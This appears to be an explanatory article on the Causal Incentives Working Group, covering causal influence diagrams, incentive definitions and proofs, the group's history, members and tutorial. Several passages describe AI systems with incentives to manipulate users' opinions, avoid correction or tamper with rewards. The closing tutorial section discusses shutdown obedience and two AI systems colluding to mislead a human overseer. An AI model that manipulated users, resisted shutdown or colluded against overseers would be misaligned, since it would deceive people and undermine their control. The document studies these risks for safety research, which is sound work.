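# The Causal Incentives Working Group, a collaboration between DeepMind and university researchers

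## What is the Causal Incentives Working Group, and what does it study?

The Causal Incentives Working Group is a research collaboration that uses causal diagrams to study what artificial intelligence (AI) systems have reason to do. Ryan Carey of the University of Oxford and Tom Everitt of the AI laboratory DeepMind founded it in late 2020, according to an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Carey then worked. Most of the people who joined them were doctoral students. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), listed thirteen members at seven institutions, including Oxford, Imperial College London and New York University. By April 2025 the group's website had a list of twenty papers, a few of them older than the group, and an invitation to write to "Tom" and join the meetings.

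DeepMind is a London company owned by Google and has been called Google DeepMind since April 2023. It builds AI systems and employs researchers, including Everitt, who work on keeping them safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a University of Oxford research institute that studied large risks to humanity's future.

A doctoral student in the United Kingdom does research for several years under an academic supervisor and submits a thesis for examination. Oxford calls the degree a DPhil, and most other universities call it a PhD. Funding and collaborators can come from outside the university. According to Carey's CV, he was a research fellow at FHI from November 2018 to July 2022, began a statistics doctorate with Robin Evans in 2020, and was an intern at DeepMind in the summer and early autumn of 2022. He could therefore keep working on the same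 diagrams in all three roles.

The group studies the incentives of AI systems. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) explained the concern behind this work, which is that an AI system may have an incentive to avoid correction, manipulate its users or interfere with its own learning, and that the way people train such systems can create these incentives without anyone noticing. Researchers can analyze a system's incentives without access to its inner workings. For example, a chess program has reason to capture its opponent's queen, so anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will try, provided it plays well enough. The group wanted to make such predictions exact, so it needed a precise description of the situation in which a system acts.

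### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows which variables influence which others. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B even if every other variable were held fixed. The arrows never form a loop. In the group's tutorial example of a garden, rain affects whether the sprinkler is on, and both affect whether the grass is green, so arrows run from rain to the sprinkler and from each of them to the grass. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of its values. These rules give the chance of rain, the chance that the sprinkler is on given the weather, and the chance that the grass is green given the rain and the sprinkler. Multiplying the three gives the probability of any combination.

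An intervention replaces one of the rules in a causal model from outside and leaves the others unchanged. *Causality: a brief introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a garden where it rains with probability 30%, the sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and the grass turns green if either one waters it. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can be certain that the day is dry, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the weather. The chance of rain stays at 30% because the intervention removes the arrow from rain to sprinkler in the causal graph. This intervention is usually written do(sprinkler = on).

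The same difference shows up when the arrow runs the other way. In an example from Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), a sprinkler is on half of the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when it is on and 10% of the time when it is off. If we observe healthy grass, the probability that the sprinkler is on is 90%. If we instead lay healthy turf on the lawn, the probability stays at 50%, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

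The group's definitions also need counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Hammond and colleagues take a day when the sprinkler has run and the lawn is green, and ask whether the lawn would have turned green without the sprinkler. Under the simple rules above, a running sprinkler implies a dry day, and on a dry day without the sprinkler, the grass would not be green. This reasoning carries a fact about the actual world, the dry weather, into an imagined one. It works only if the model separates background chance, such as the weather, from rules that determine everything else exactly. This requirement is demanding because people seldom know such exact rules outside simple examples.

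The modeller also chooses the variables. A reader of the 2023 post objected that different observers might divide the world up differently. A co-author agreed, adding that the group mostly used causality as a language for describing AI systems precisely.

### Putting a decision-maker into the graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are its utilities, the quantities it tries to maximize. The remaining nodes are chance nodes, whose values are set by their rules. (The group's 2021 conference paper calls them structure nodes.) In the tutorial's version of the garden, the words "Agent decides" replace the rule for the sprinkler. Hammond and colleagues name the agent Mr Jones. Rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is his decision and the greenness of the grass is his utility. In the diagram, chance nodes have rounded corners, decisions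 are rectangles and utilities are diamonds. A dashed arrow from rain to the sprinkler shows that Mr Jones can see the weather before he decides.

Mr Jones still has to choose a policy, a rule that determines what he does based on what he sees. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility, which here means watering whenever it is dry. When it rains, watering and not watering are equally good. Once he has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal graph again, and all the tools for interventions and counterfactuals apply.

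Decision analysts had used influence diagrams for decades to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021), a paper for the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), used them instead to predict what a trained system would do if it pursued its objective well. It also required every arrow to be causal, which older influence diagrams did not.

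A single causal diagram can show several kinds of incentive. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, uses the example of Mr Jones, who receives a weather forecast and a newspaper. The forecast has value of information because seeing it helps him water better, while the newspaper's arrival has none. He would also gain from controlling the weather if he could. Finally, he has a response incentive on the forecast, meaning that any optimal policy changes what he does when the forecast changes. Designers may want an AI system to respond in this way to a command to switch off, but may not want a hiring system to respond to an applicant's gender. Later papers in the group's list add further agents (causal games) and extra nodes for the rules themselves (mechanised graphs).

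### The instrumental control incentive

An earlier definition of incentives counted every variable that an agent would like to set if it had the power, including those it cannot influence, such as the weather. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. They introduced the term "control incentive" for a concept that covers only what an agent can influence through its own decision. The AAAI paper renamed it the "instrumental control incentive".

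The definition compares two numbers. Take a policy that is optimal for the agent and work out its expected utility, given what the agent observes. Then work it out again with one change: the variable X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other option d, while everything else still follows from what the agent actually chose. If the two numbers differ under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. In symbols,

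$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D]$$

where π* is an optimal policy, *pa*<sub>D</sub> is what the agent observes before deciding, and the subscript X<sub>d</sub> marks the change to X. The 2020 version spelled out two conditions that the AAAI wording leaves implicit: the observed situation must be one that can occur, and a single alternative d is enough.

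Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this more simply by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that acts through every other route. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

The diagram alone, without any numbers, is enough to check whether such an incentive is possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path, following the arrows forward, from the decision through X to a utility node. X may also be the utility node itself. In the garden, the path from sprinkler to grass gives Mr Jones an incentive on the grass. No path leads from the sprinkler to the weather, so he can't have this kind of incentive on the weather, however much he would like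 to control it.

The path is necessary because without it the two numbers are equal. If no path runs from the decision to X, a different choice would have left X unchanged. If no path runs from X to utility, changing X has no effect on utility. For the other direction, it is enough to build one model in which the incentive exists. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is zero. The best choice is 1, which earns a utility of 1. If X is instead set to the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the utility drops to 0.

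The second half of the proof also shows that a path alone does not establish that a particular model has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues say that a graph with such a path "admits" the incentive, meaning that some model with those arrows has it, though others may not. A missing path rules the incentive out for every model with that graph, so the test is most useful to a designer who wants assurance that some incentive is absent.

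### An invented recommender

The AAAI paper's safety example is a system that picks posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. Its designers want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests, without changing the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the definition.

A recommender chooses between a neutral post and a slanted one. The slanted post changes the user's opinion with probability 0.5, and the neutral post never changes it. The recommender gets a utility of 10 from clicks if the opinion has changed and 4 if it has not, minus 1 if it showed the slanted post. In the diagram, arrows run from the post to the opinion, from the opinion to utility, and directly from the post to utility to represent the subtracted 1.

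| Case | Chance of a changed opinion | Expected value of clicks | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Slanted post | 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Slanted post, opinion held where the neutral post would leave it | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The slanted post is the optimal choice, with a utility of 6 against 4 for the neutral post. The last row is the counterfactual in the definition: the user sees the slanted post but keeps the opinion that the neutral post would have left. Utility falls from 6 to 3, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. Switching from the neutral to the slanted post raises utility by 2, which is a gain of 3 from the change in opinion minus a loss of 1 from the cost. Without the change in opinion, the slanted post would be the worse choice, with 3 against 4.

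An instrumental control incentive means that influence over a variable would matter to the agent's utility. In the example, the incentive disappears if clicks are worth 4 whatever the user thinks, even though the arrows stay the same. If the original numbers are kept but the cost of the slanted post rises to 4, that post earns 3 and the neutral post earns 4, so an optimal recommender leaves the user's opinion alone. The incentive is still there, because a neutral post combined with the opinion that a slanted one would have produced is worth 7 instead of 4. Whether the agent exerts its influence also depends on the other effects of its choice.

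Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained user model predicts it would get from a user with the original opinions. The influenced opinions then no longer affect the recommender's utility, which removes the incentive to influence them. In the invented example, the slanted post now scores 3 and the neutral post 4, so the recommender shows the neutral one.

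### Objections and limits

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman doubted that this repair would work in a system that has to learn from data. They imagined a mobile game whose matchmaking software earns money when players buy weapons. A player who loses to a stronger opponent carrying an expensive mace starts to rank the mace above an equally good, cheaper sword, and also starts learning to fight with a mace. The repaired software should predict purchases as if the player's ranking had never changed. But in its data the ranking and the skill always change together, so a predictor that treats mace skill as the reason for buying maces fits every observation. Software that relies on this predictor keeps steering players toward the mace.

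One of the 2020 paper's authors replied that the absence of the incentive had never meant that a variable was safe from influence. The concept covers only influence as a means to an end, so an agent may still change a variable as a side effect. The team had just added the word "instrumental" to the concept's name to mark that difference. The critics answered that the software could also learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. That seems right about trained systems, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns an optimal agent in a model whose arrows and rules are already known.

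In his thesis, Carey used a separate concept, the impact incentive, to study side effects. It applies when every optimal policy changes a variable from what it would have been under some baseline policy, whatever the reason. The graphical test requires only that the variable and some utility node both lie downstream of the decision, not that a single path runs through both. For example, a recommender might show persuasive videos merely because users already like to click on them, and still change users' opinions.

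He also described a problem for anyone who draws these diagrams for real systems. Some software learns a score for each available action and then picks the action with the highest score. If the whole learning system is treated as the agent and has two steps in which to earn reward, the future state of its environment lies on a path to utility, so that state passes the test. If only the part that picks the top-scoring action is treated as the agent, its effect on the future state becomes a side effect, and the diagram no longer shows an incentive even though the software hasn't changed.

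Everitt and colleagues listed further limits in the AAAI paper. The path test cannot rank incentives by strength, it assumes that someone already knows the causal relationships, and diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. They argued that the need for causal knowledge is less demanding than it sounds, because designers often know a system's arrows from having built it. This is more convincing for the arrow from clicks to reward, which an engineer writes down, than for the one from posts to opinions. The paper's results also cover only a single decision. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes the framework as descriptive, meaning that it can identify the incentives an agent already has. That paper instead sets out to install incentives in running software and measure whether behaviour changes.

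Even so, the definition and its path test reappear in work by different groups of people. The AAAI paper's five authors gave addresses at DeepMind, Oxford, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, also in Toronto. Carey extended the same results in a thesis for Oxford's statistics department, and the 2023 tutorial that taught them was credited to two Oxford researchers and one from Google DeepMind.

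## How did the group begin?

Work on the group's central idea began at DeepMind almost two years before the group had a name. On 25 January 2019, Everitt gave a talk to machine learning researchers at the University of Cambridge, titled *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, 2019). He asked which variables an AI system would gain from observing, beyond those already available to it, and which it would gain from controlling, beyond its own actions. He proposed reading both answers off a diagram of the system's objective and surroundings, so that designers could see which parts need extra protection. For example, an employer may not want a program that screens job applications to use the candidate's race.

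### The first preprint

A month later, Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg set out the full argument in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a DeepMind preprint dated 27 February 2019. A preprint is a paper that researchers make public before a journal or conference has accepted it.

Their running example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The right amount depends on how active the person is, which the program cannot observe. Its inputs are a fitness tracker's step count and the distance walked, which the tracker estimates from the step count.

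An agent has an "observation incentive" for a variable if seeing it would raise the highest expected utility the agent can reach. The program has one for physical activity and for the step count, which is its only clue to activity. It has none for the estimated distance, because the estimate adds no information to the step count.

The test for this uses only the arrows. A variable passes if information can still flow from it to a utility node that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. An observed variable in the middle of a chain blocks the flow, as the step count does between activity and estimated distance. An observed variable that is a common effect of two others links them. Someone who sees a high step count and learns that the tracker overcounts has reason to lower their guess about the person's activity. Earlier researchers had shown that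 an agent loses nothing by ignoring an observation that fails this test. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse, that whenever a variable passes, it is worth observing in some model with the same arrows.

An agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable's rule. The test is to delete the arrows from useless observations into the decision, and then look for a directed path from the variable to utility. The calorie program would gain from making the person more active and from better tracker firmware, which would make the step count more accurate. Everitt and colleagues called the first a direct incentive and the second an incentive for information.

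Their safety example is a question-answering system that gets a reward when its answers are correct. If investors trust it and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, they may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. In the diagram, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy in 2017, the "counterfactual oracle", which tosses a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on how it compares with what actually happens. Each outcome removes one of the two arrows that let the system increase its reward through manipulation.

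On tails, however, the system still has an intervention incentive on the world by the 2019 definition, because a more predictable world would earn it more reward. Everitt and colleagues had to add that the system cannot act on this incentive. They acknowledged the same problem elsewhere in the preprint, noting that people may wish gravity were weaker but can do little about it. They defended the broad definition because a diagram only approximates reality, so an agent might find a means of control that its designers had left out of the diagram.

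### Carey and Pearl's causal models

In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Carey recalls talking with Everitt at FHI in 2019, without giving the month, about the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models and how they might apply to problems in AI safety. The February preprint lists fifteen people in its thanks for discussions or comments on drafts, but neither Carey nor his later co-author Eric Langlois is among them. Their collaboration with Everitt on incentives therefore probably began after that paper, though their absence from the list is weak evidence.

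Everitt already knew Pearl's work and had cited his book *Causality* in February, but the first preprint made little use of it. Its diagrams were Bayesian networks, in which arrows need only describe probabilities, and it introduced a causal interpretation when it reached the question of control.

The collaboration had a result by the end of 2019. Carey's CV lists two talks at DeepMind events that year, a safety seminar and a workshop in Iceland, both called "The Incentives that Shape Behaviour". Carey, Langlois, Everitt and Legg released a preprint with the same title in January 2020. Carey listed his affiliation as Oxford, and Langlois listed DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

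### What the 2020 preprint changed

Carey and colleagues criticized the 2019 definitions using two examples. One was a chess program with an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately. The other was a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The 2019 definition gives the pilot an observation incentive because knowing the altitude would help the pilot fly better, but the altitude cannot affect anything the pilot does. Carey and colleagues wanted concepts that describe what actually shapes a decision.

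This required a more detailed model. The 2019 definitions compare average utilities, which can be calculated from probabilities alone. Counterfactuals also need exact rules for how variables depend on one another, so Carey and colleagues built on Pearl's structural causal models, in which all randomness comes from background variables. They added decisions and utilities and called the result a structural causal influence model. The statistician Philip Dawid had proposed a similar model in 2002.

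They used this model to define two new incentives, one of which was the control incentive, later renamed the instrumental control incentive. This definition resolves the awkward case of the counterfactual oracle, which has no control incentive on the world whichever way the coin lands. When it lands tails, no arrow runs from the oracle's answer to the world, and when it lands heads, no arrow runs from the world to the reward.

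The other was the response incentive, which the gardener Mr Jones has on his weather forecast. Formally, an agent has one on a variable X if for every optimal policy there is a value *x* and a setting ε of the background variables such that

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

where D is the decision the agent takes and D<sub>x</sub> is the decision it would have taken had X been set to *x*.

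Carey and colleagues illustrated this with a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a response incentive on the number of graduate students in the class, because the lecturer knows that number and it affects attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no response incentive on it because the lecturer can't know about it in advance. The lecturer has read the reviews of their latest paper, but has no response incentive on them because they have no bearing on the test.

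### One paper out of two

On 2 February 2021, Everitt and colleagues posted the joint paper *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective*, which they also published at that year's AAAI conference. They wrote that it "combines material from two preprints". Its five authors are everyone named on either preprint except Barnes.

The joint paper kept the 2019 concepts and theorems but renamed observation incentives "value of information" and intervention incentives "value of control", terms decision analysts had long used. The new names met the 2020 objection, though the paper still used the word "incentive" for the two concepts from 2020.

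| Question about a variable X | 2019 preprint | 2020 preprint | Joint paper, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the agent gain from observing X? | Observation incentive | Used only for comparison | Value of information |
| Would the agent gain from setting the rule for X? | Intervention incentive | Used only for comparison | Value of control |
| Does every optimal policy respond to X? | None | Response incentive | Response incentive |
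| Does the agent's influence over X matter to its utility? | None | Control incentive | Instrumental control incentive |

Value of information keeps the definition of the 2019 observation incentive. It applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since an agent cannot observe the consequences of a choice before making it. Value of control compares the best the agent can do in the model as it stands with the best it could do if it also chose a new rule *g* for X:

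$$\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}]$$

where π is the agent's policy and U<sub>g</sub> is the utility under the new rule.

Some invented numbers for the calorie program illustrate these concepts. Suppose a person is equally likely to be active or inactive, the step count indicates which with 80% accuracy, and the program gets a utility of 10 if its recommendation suits the person and 0 otherwise. Without the step count, the program can only guess, so its expected utility is 5. With the step count, its expected utility is 8, so the count has value of information. Observing activity directly would raise expected utility to 10, so activity has value of information too. New firmware that made the count perfectly accurate would also raise expected utility from 8 to 10, so the count has value of control. Under the best policy, the recommendation depends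 on the count. If an active person had been inactive, the count would usually have been lower and the recommendation different, so the program has a response incentive on activity even though it never observes it.

The three concepts often go together, but two variables in the 2019 preprint separate them. One is the person's dirty gym clothes, an effect of exercise. The other is the tracker's designer, whose skill affects the firmware, in a version of the example where the program knows exactly which firmware the tracker runs. The tests from the joint paper give the following results for these diagrams.

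| Variable | Can it have value of information? | Can it have value of control? | Can there be a response incentive on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated walking distance | No | No | No |
| Dirty gym clothes | Yes | No | No |
| Tracker designer | No | Yes | Yes |

Dirty clothes are evidence of exercise, but getting them dirty some other way doesn't make anyone fitter. A better designer would have produced a better tracker, but once the program knows the firmware, it learns nothing more from facts about the designer.

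Everitt and colleagues also simplified the test for a response incentive. The 2020 test required a directed path from X to something the agent observes, a directed path from the decision to utility, and a flow of information between that observation and utility. The 2021 test deletes the arrows from useless observations into the decision and checks whether a directed path from X to the decision remains. The two tests give the same answer, because an arrow survives the deletion exactly when the observation meets the last two conditions. The 2019 preprint had already used this deletion step in its test for control. Nielsen and Jensen had tried in 1999 to prove that the test for value of information cannot be improved, and Everitt and colleagues described their own proof as the first correct one.

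The joint paper's fairness example needs material from both preprints. A university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, school affects education, and education affects grades. The program has a response incentive on race, because the school it relies on would have been different had the applicant's race been different. Race has no value of information, because knowing it would not improve the prediction once the program knows the school. If the university hides the school from the program, race gains value of information, but the response incentive disappears because the program no longer sees anything that race affects.

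The two preprints lead to different verdicts on this example. In the 2019 account, fairness depends on whether a program has reason to infer a sensitive trait, and the program that sees the school has no reason to infer race. But Carey and colleagues proved in 2020 that when there is a response incentive on race, no optimal policy is counterfactually fair, meaning that the decision about a person would be the same if their race had been different. With both concepts in one framework, a designer can see that the disagreement is about what fairness requires. This also explains why the Causal Incentives Working Group marks both preprints on its website as "superseded" by the joint paper, although it doesn't withdraw their results.

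### The name and its date

The Future of Humanity Institute dated the founding to late 2020 and announced that the group included researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto as well as the two founders. The institute credited the group with four papers since then. Two were for the 2021 AAAI conference: the joint paper, and a study by Langlois and Everitt of how learning systems behave when people override their actions. The third, for a conference on multi-agent systems, extended influence diagrams to games. The fourth, which the philosophy journal *Synthese* had accepted, was about systems that tamper with their own reward.

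Much of this work predated the group. The joint paper's ideas dated from 2019 and January 2020, and the 2020 preprint cited a version of the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and Marcus Hutter. Conferences take months to review submissions, so both AAAI papers must have been nearly finished when the group formed. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues dated their first papers on the subject to about two years earlier.

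Carey's CV dates his co-founding from 2021. The announcement is probably more reliable because it was written closer to the founding. It is undated, but it describes the *Synthese* paper as accepted, so FHI seems to have posted it in 2021. The CV lists papers from 2023, so it was written at least two years after the founding. The two dates could be only weeks apart, or Carey may have counted from when the group became public. Neither document mentions a first meeting or a formal agreement between FHI and DeepMind. Both come from Carey's side, the announcement from his employer and the CV from him.

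People who later wrote papers for the group were already reading its founders' drafts. The 2019 preprint thanks James Fox and Silvia Chiappa, and the 2020 preprint thanks them again, along with Lewis Hammond and Chris van Merwijk. Fox and Hammond co-authored the multi-agent paper in 2021, and van Merwijk and Chiappa each wrote a paper with Carey and Everitt for the 2022 AAAI conference. At first, the group's name served to present these people and their papers as one programme, which the group's website extends back to 2019.

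The multi-agent paper also shows that the work had spread beyond DeepMind. In February 2019, Everitt, Ortega and Legg had promised a second part of their preprint, on diagrams with several decisions and several agents. The group's website lists no such sequel. The 2021 paper on games that it does list has five authors, and only Everitt is from the original three.

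## Who took part, and how did they meet?

The group's co-authors and its listed members overlap only partly. The Future of Humanity Institute named only the two founders in its announcement, but the bylines on the four papers it listed suggest who the other researchers, from Oxford and Toronto, were. Eric Langlois is the only co-author from Toronto, so he is almost certainly the Toronto researcher. The Oxford co-authors are Carey, James Fox, Lewis Hammond and Fox's two doctoral supervisors, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge. The supervisors are on neither of the later member lists, so they may have taken part only as co-authors.

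Two slides, each with thirteen names, give fuller lists. Carey and colleagues showed the first on 31 July 2023, in their tutorial at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Everitt showed the second on 7 May 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where he presented *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The last column of the table shows who had written at least one of the twenty papers on the group's website by April 2025.

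| Person | Institution | July 2023 | May 2024 | Paper on the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Everitt | Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jon Richens | Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ryan Carey | Oxford | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| James Fox | Oxford | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis Hammond | Oxford | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| David Hyland | Oxford | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shreshth Malik | Oxford | Yes | No | No |
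| Matt MacDermott | Imperial College London | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Francis Rhys Ward | Imperial College London | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sebastian Benthall | New York University | Yes | Yes | No |
| Milad Kazemi | King's College | Yes | Yes | No |
| Damiano Fornasiere | University of Barcelona | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reuben Adams | University College London (UCL) | Yes | No | No |
| Alvin Ånestrand | Chalmers | No | Yes | No |
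| Cristina Garbacea | Chicago | No | Yes | No |

Eleven people are on both slides. Malik and Adams are missing from the second, and Ånestrand and Garbacea are new. The slides include no reasons for the changes, but the group had no visible formalities, so a person could leave simply by no longer coming. The group's connection to Toronto had ended by 2023, and Langlois's latest paper on the website is from 2021. The two newcomers came from institutions that had no members in the group before, one in Sweden and the other in the United States.

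Writing a paper did not make someone a member. The website credits 26 people with at least one paper, but only seven of them are on either slide. In his thesis, Carey thanked seven collaborators on this line of research, of whom only Fox and Hammond are on the slides. Members also did not have to write papers, since six of the thirteen people on each slide have none on the website.

Members described their ties to the group loosely. MacDermott's profile at Imperial College London describes him as "part of" the group. Carey, who co-founded it, wrote on his University of Oxford page that he collaborates with it. Membership most likely meant coming to the meetings.

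### How people joined

Anyone working on a related topic could join the Causal Incentives Working Group's meetings by writing to Everitt. The group's web page opens with a more general invitation to anyone who wants to collaborate on related problems.

Everitt repeated the offer when he spoke at ICLR. His slide listed the thirteen names, followed by a fourteenth place with a question mark and the word "You". He showed the list at the start and end of the talk, although the paper he was presenting had only two authors, both at DeepMind.

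Some people came through colleagues. In his thesis, *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024), Fox named Hyland as a member of his Oxford research group, so Hyland probably heard of the work there. Fox also thanked Everitt for taking "a chance on me", which suggests that Everitt had some choice in whom he worked with. It is not clear how many strangers wrote to Everitt or whether he turned any away.

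At least one reader approached the group publicly, offering a compilation of related material under one of its blog posts. Everitt replied that he would ask others in the group who might like to talk further. His reply is preserved on GreaterWrong, which mirrors the forum where the post appeared.

### Meetings and reading

The invitation on the website is the best evidence that the group held meetings. Fox adds a little in his thesis, where he thanked the group's members, especially Carey, MacDermott, Ward and Richens, for "all our thought-provoking debates". He described his Oxford research group in more detail, mentioning its shared workspace, meetings, and formal dinners with wine and the card game Hanabi.

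The website, the slides and the acknowledgements in Fox's and Carey's theses give no frequency, place or format for the group's meetings. Some people very likely joined by video, because the 2023 members worked in London, Oxford, Barcelona and New York, and the group formed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Fox was starting his doctorate. Members in Oxford and London could easily have met in person as well, but nothing in these sources confirms it.

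None of them mentions a reading group either. The website does have a reading list that serves as a course for newcomers, and a person could work through it alone. For causality, it starts with *The Book of Why*, an accessible introduction, and continues with *A Primer*, which has exercises. The last and hardest book is Pearl's *Causality*, with a note that chapters 1, 3 and 7 matter most. For AI safety, it lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, some later books and overview papers, and two online courses.

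An outside study group used the 2021 AAAI paper by Everitt and colleagues to guide one of its sessions, following up on its discussion of causal influence diagrams the week before. The event notice attributes the paper to the Causal Incentives Working Group in the third person, so this was not one of the working group's own meetings. The working group's website doesn't mention any reading sessions.

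### The website

The group presented itself to the public through its website. Most of the site is a single list of papers, newest first, with the authors, the venue and usually a summary of a sentence or two. A 2022 paper, for example, is summarized with the question of how to let a system increase user engagement without manipulating the user. Many entries also link to slides, videos or longer summaries. The site then lists two pieces of software, one for analyzing influence diagrams and one for drawing them, followed by the reading list and the invitation to write to Everitt.

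Someone deciding whether to contact the group could quickly see on its website what it worked on and which papers had replaced older ones. The site had much less information about how the group ran. Its April 2025 text has no account of the meetings, and the group describes itself there only as "a collection of researchers" who use causal models to understand agents and design safe and fair algorithms.

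### Five posts by several hands

In 2023, the group published a series of blog posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of task. According to the dates on GreaterWrong, the introduction appeared on 12 June and the fifth post on 21 July.

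In the introduction, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues presented the group's papers as parts of one project. They argued that many concepts in AI safety are fundamentally about causes. They described an agent as a system whose goals cause its behaviour, an intention as a reason for acting, and harm as depending on how someone's well-being was influenced. Two of the group's papers had shown how to represent real systems as causal models, the AAAI paper had shown how to analyze such models, and a fourth had used the analysis to improve a system's design. They hoped the series would lead other researchers "to join our effort".

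The people who signed each post did so by name, "representing the Causal Incentives Working Group". Everitt signed all five. The first name changed with the subject:

| Post | First name on the post |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Everitt |
| Causality | Hammond |
| Agency | MacDermott |
| Incentives | Everitt |
| Reward hacking | Ward |

Hammond had led the group's paper on causality in games, and MacDermott had helped write its paper on how to recognize an agent, so the order of names on each post probably reflects who led the writing. The introduction has eight authors, while *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, has five and thanks Carey for his help instead of listing him as an author.

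At least ten of the thirteen people on the July 2023 slide signed one or more posts. Among them were Benthall, Kazemi and Malik, none of whom has a paper on the website, so the series let members contribute publicly without taking on a research project. Zac Kenton of DeepMind was the first author of the paper on recognizing agents, but the introduction only thanks him.

The series stopped unfinished, and its page still lists only five titles. The opening description lists six planned subjects: agency, incentives, misspecification (giving a system the wrong objective), generalisation, fairness and corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction). The last three never got their own posts. Everitt told a reader that a sixth post would go much deeper into predictions about unfamiliar situations. He later apologized that a post had "got stuck on the backburner" and said its content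 would come largely from his paper with Richens on the same subject.

### The tutorial

The tutorial at UAI took place ten days after the fifth post and grew out of earlier talks. Everitt (2022) had already covered incentives, agents, side effects, generalisation and the manipulation of preferences in a talk at UCL on 26 August 2022. An older copy of the group's website, indexed by NetAtlas, links to earlier versions of the tutorial at UCL and at an AAAI conference.

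By July 2023, the group had divided the material among three speakers. Everitt covered the introduction, the basics of causality, generalisation and the conclusions. Carey covered fairness, unethical influence and human control, and Fox covered what an agent is and systems with several agents. Carey had helped to write the main papers behind his parts, but Fox also taught a six-author paper on recognizing agents that he hadn't helped to write. The speakers evidently knew one another's work well enough to present it to specialists.

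Carey's part on human control was the most complete piece of theory. It concerns a person who watches an AI system and can order it to shut down. The person sees some information, *pa*<sub>H</sub>, and gives a command H, where H = 0 means "shut down". S = 0 means that the system has shut down, and U is the person's utility. Carey's slides set out three conditions:

$$\text{Obedience: } S_{H=0}=0$$

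$$\text{Vigilance: if } \mathbb{E}[U\mid pa_H]<\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid pa_H], \text{ then } H=0$$

$$\text{Caution: } \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0$$

Obedience means that the system shuts down when told to. Vigilance means that the person gives the order whenever they expect, based on the information available, to be better off with the system shut down. Caution means that shutting the system down does no harm on average. Together, the three guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least zero.

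If the person sees something that makes shutdown the better option, a vigilant person gives the order and an obedient system shuts down. So whatever the person sees, they do at least as well as they would under shutdown, and caution means that shutdown gives them at least zero on average.

The guarantee depends heavily on the person, who may fail to give the order if the system has misled them or they are not paying attention. In that case, vigilance no longer holds. The slides describe an alternative called shutdown alignment, which together with caution gives the same guarantee without a vigilant person, but the speakers judged it less robust than vigilance combined with obedience.

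Fox's example with several agents was also about oversight. An AI assistant produces some work, and a second AI system, the helper, helps a human judge it. The helper is supposed to criticize bad work, but the two systems might instead collude to manipulate the human. Fox asked how the assistant would behave if someone changed the helper to always approve.

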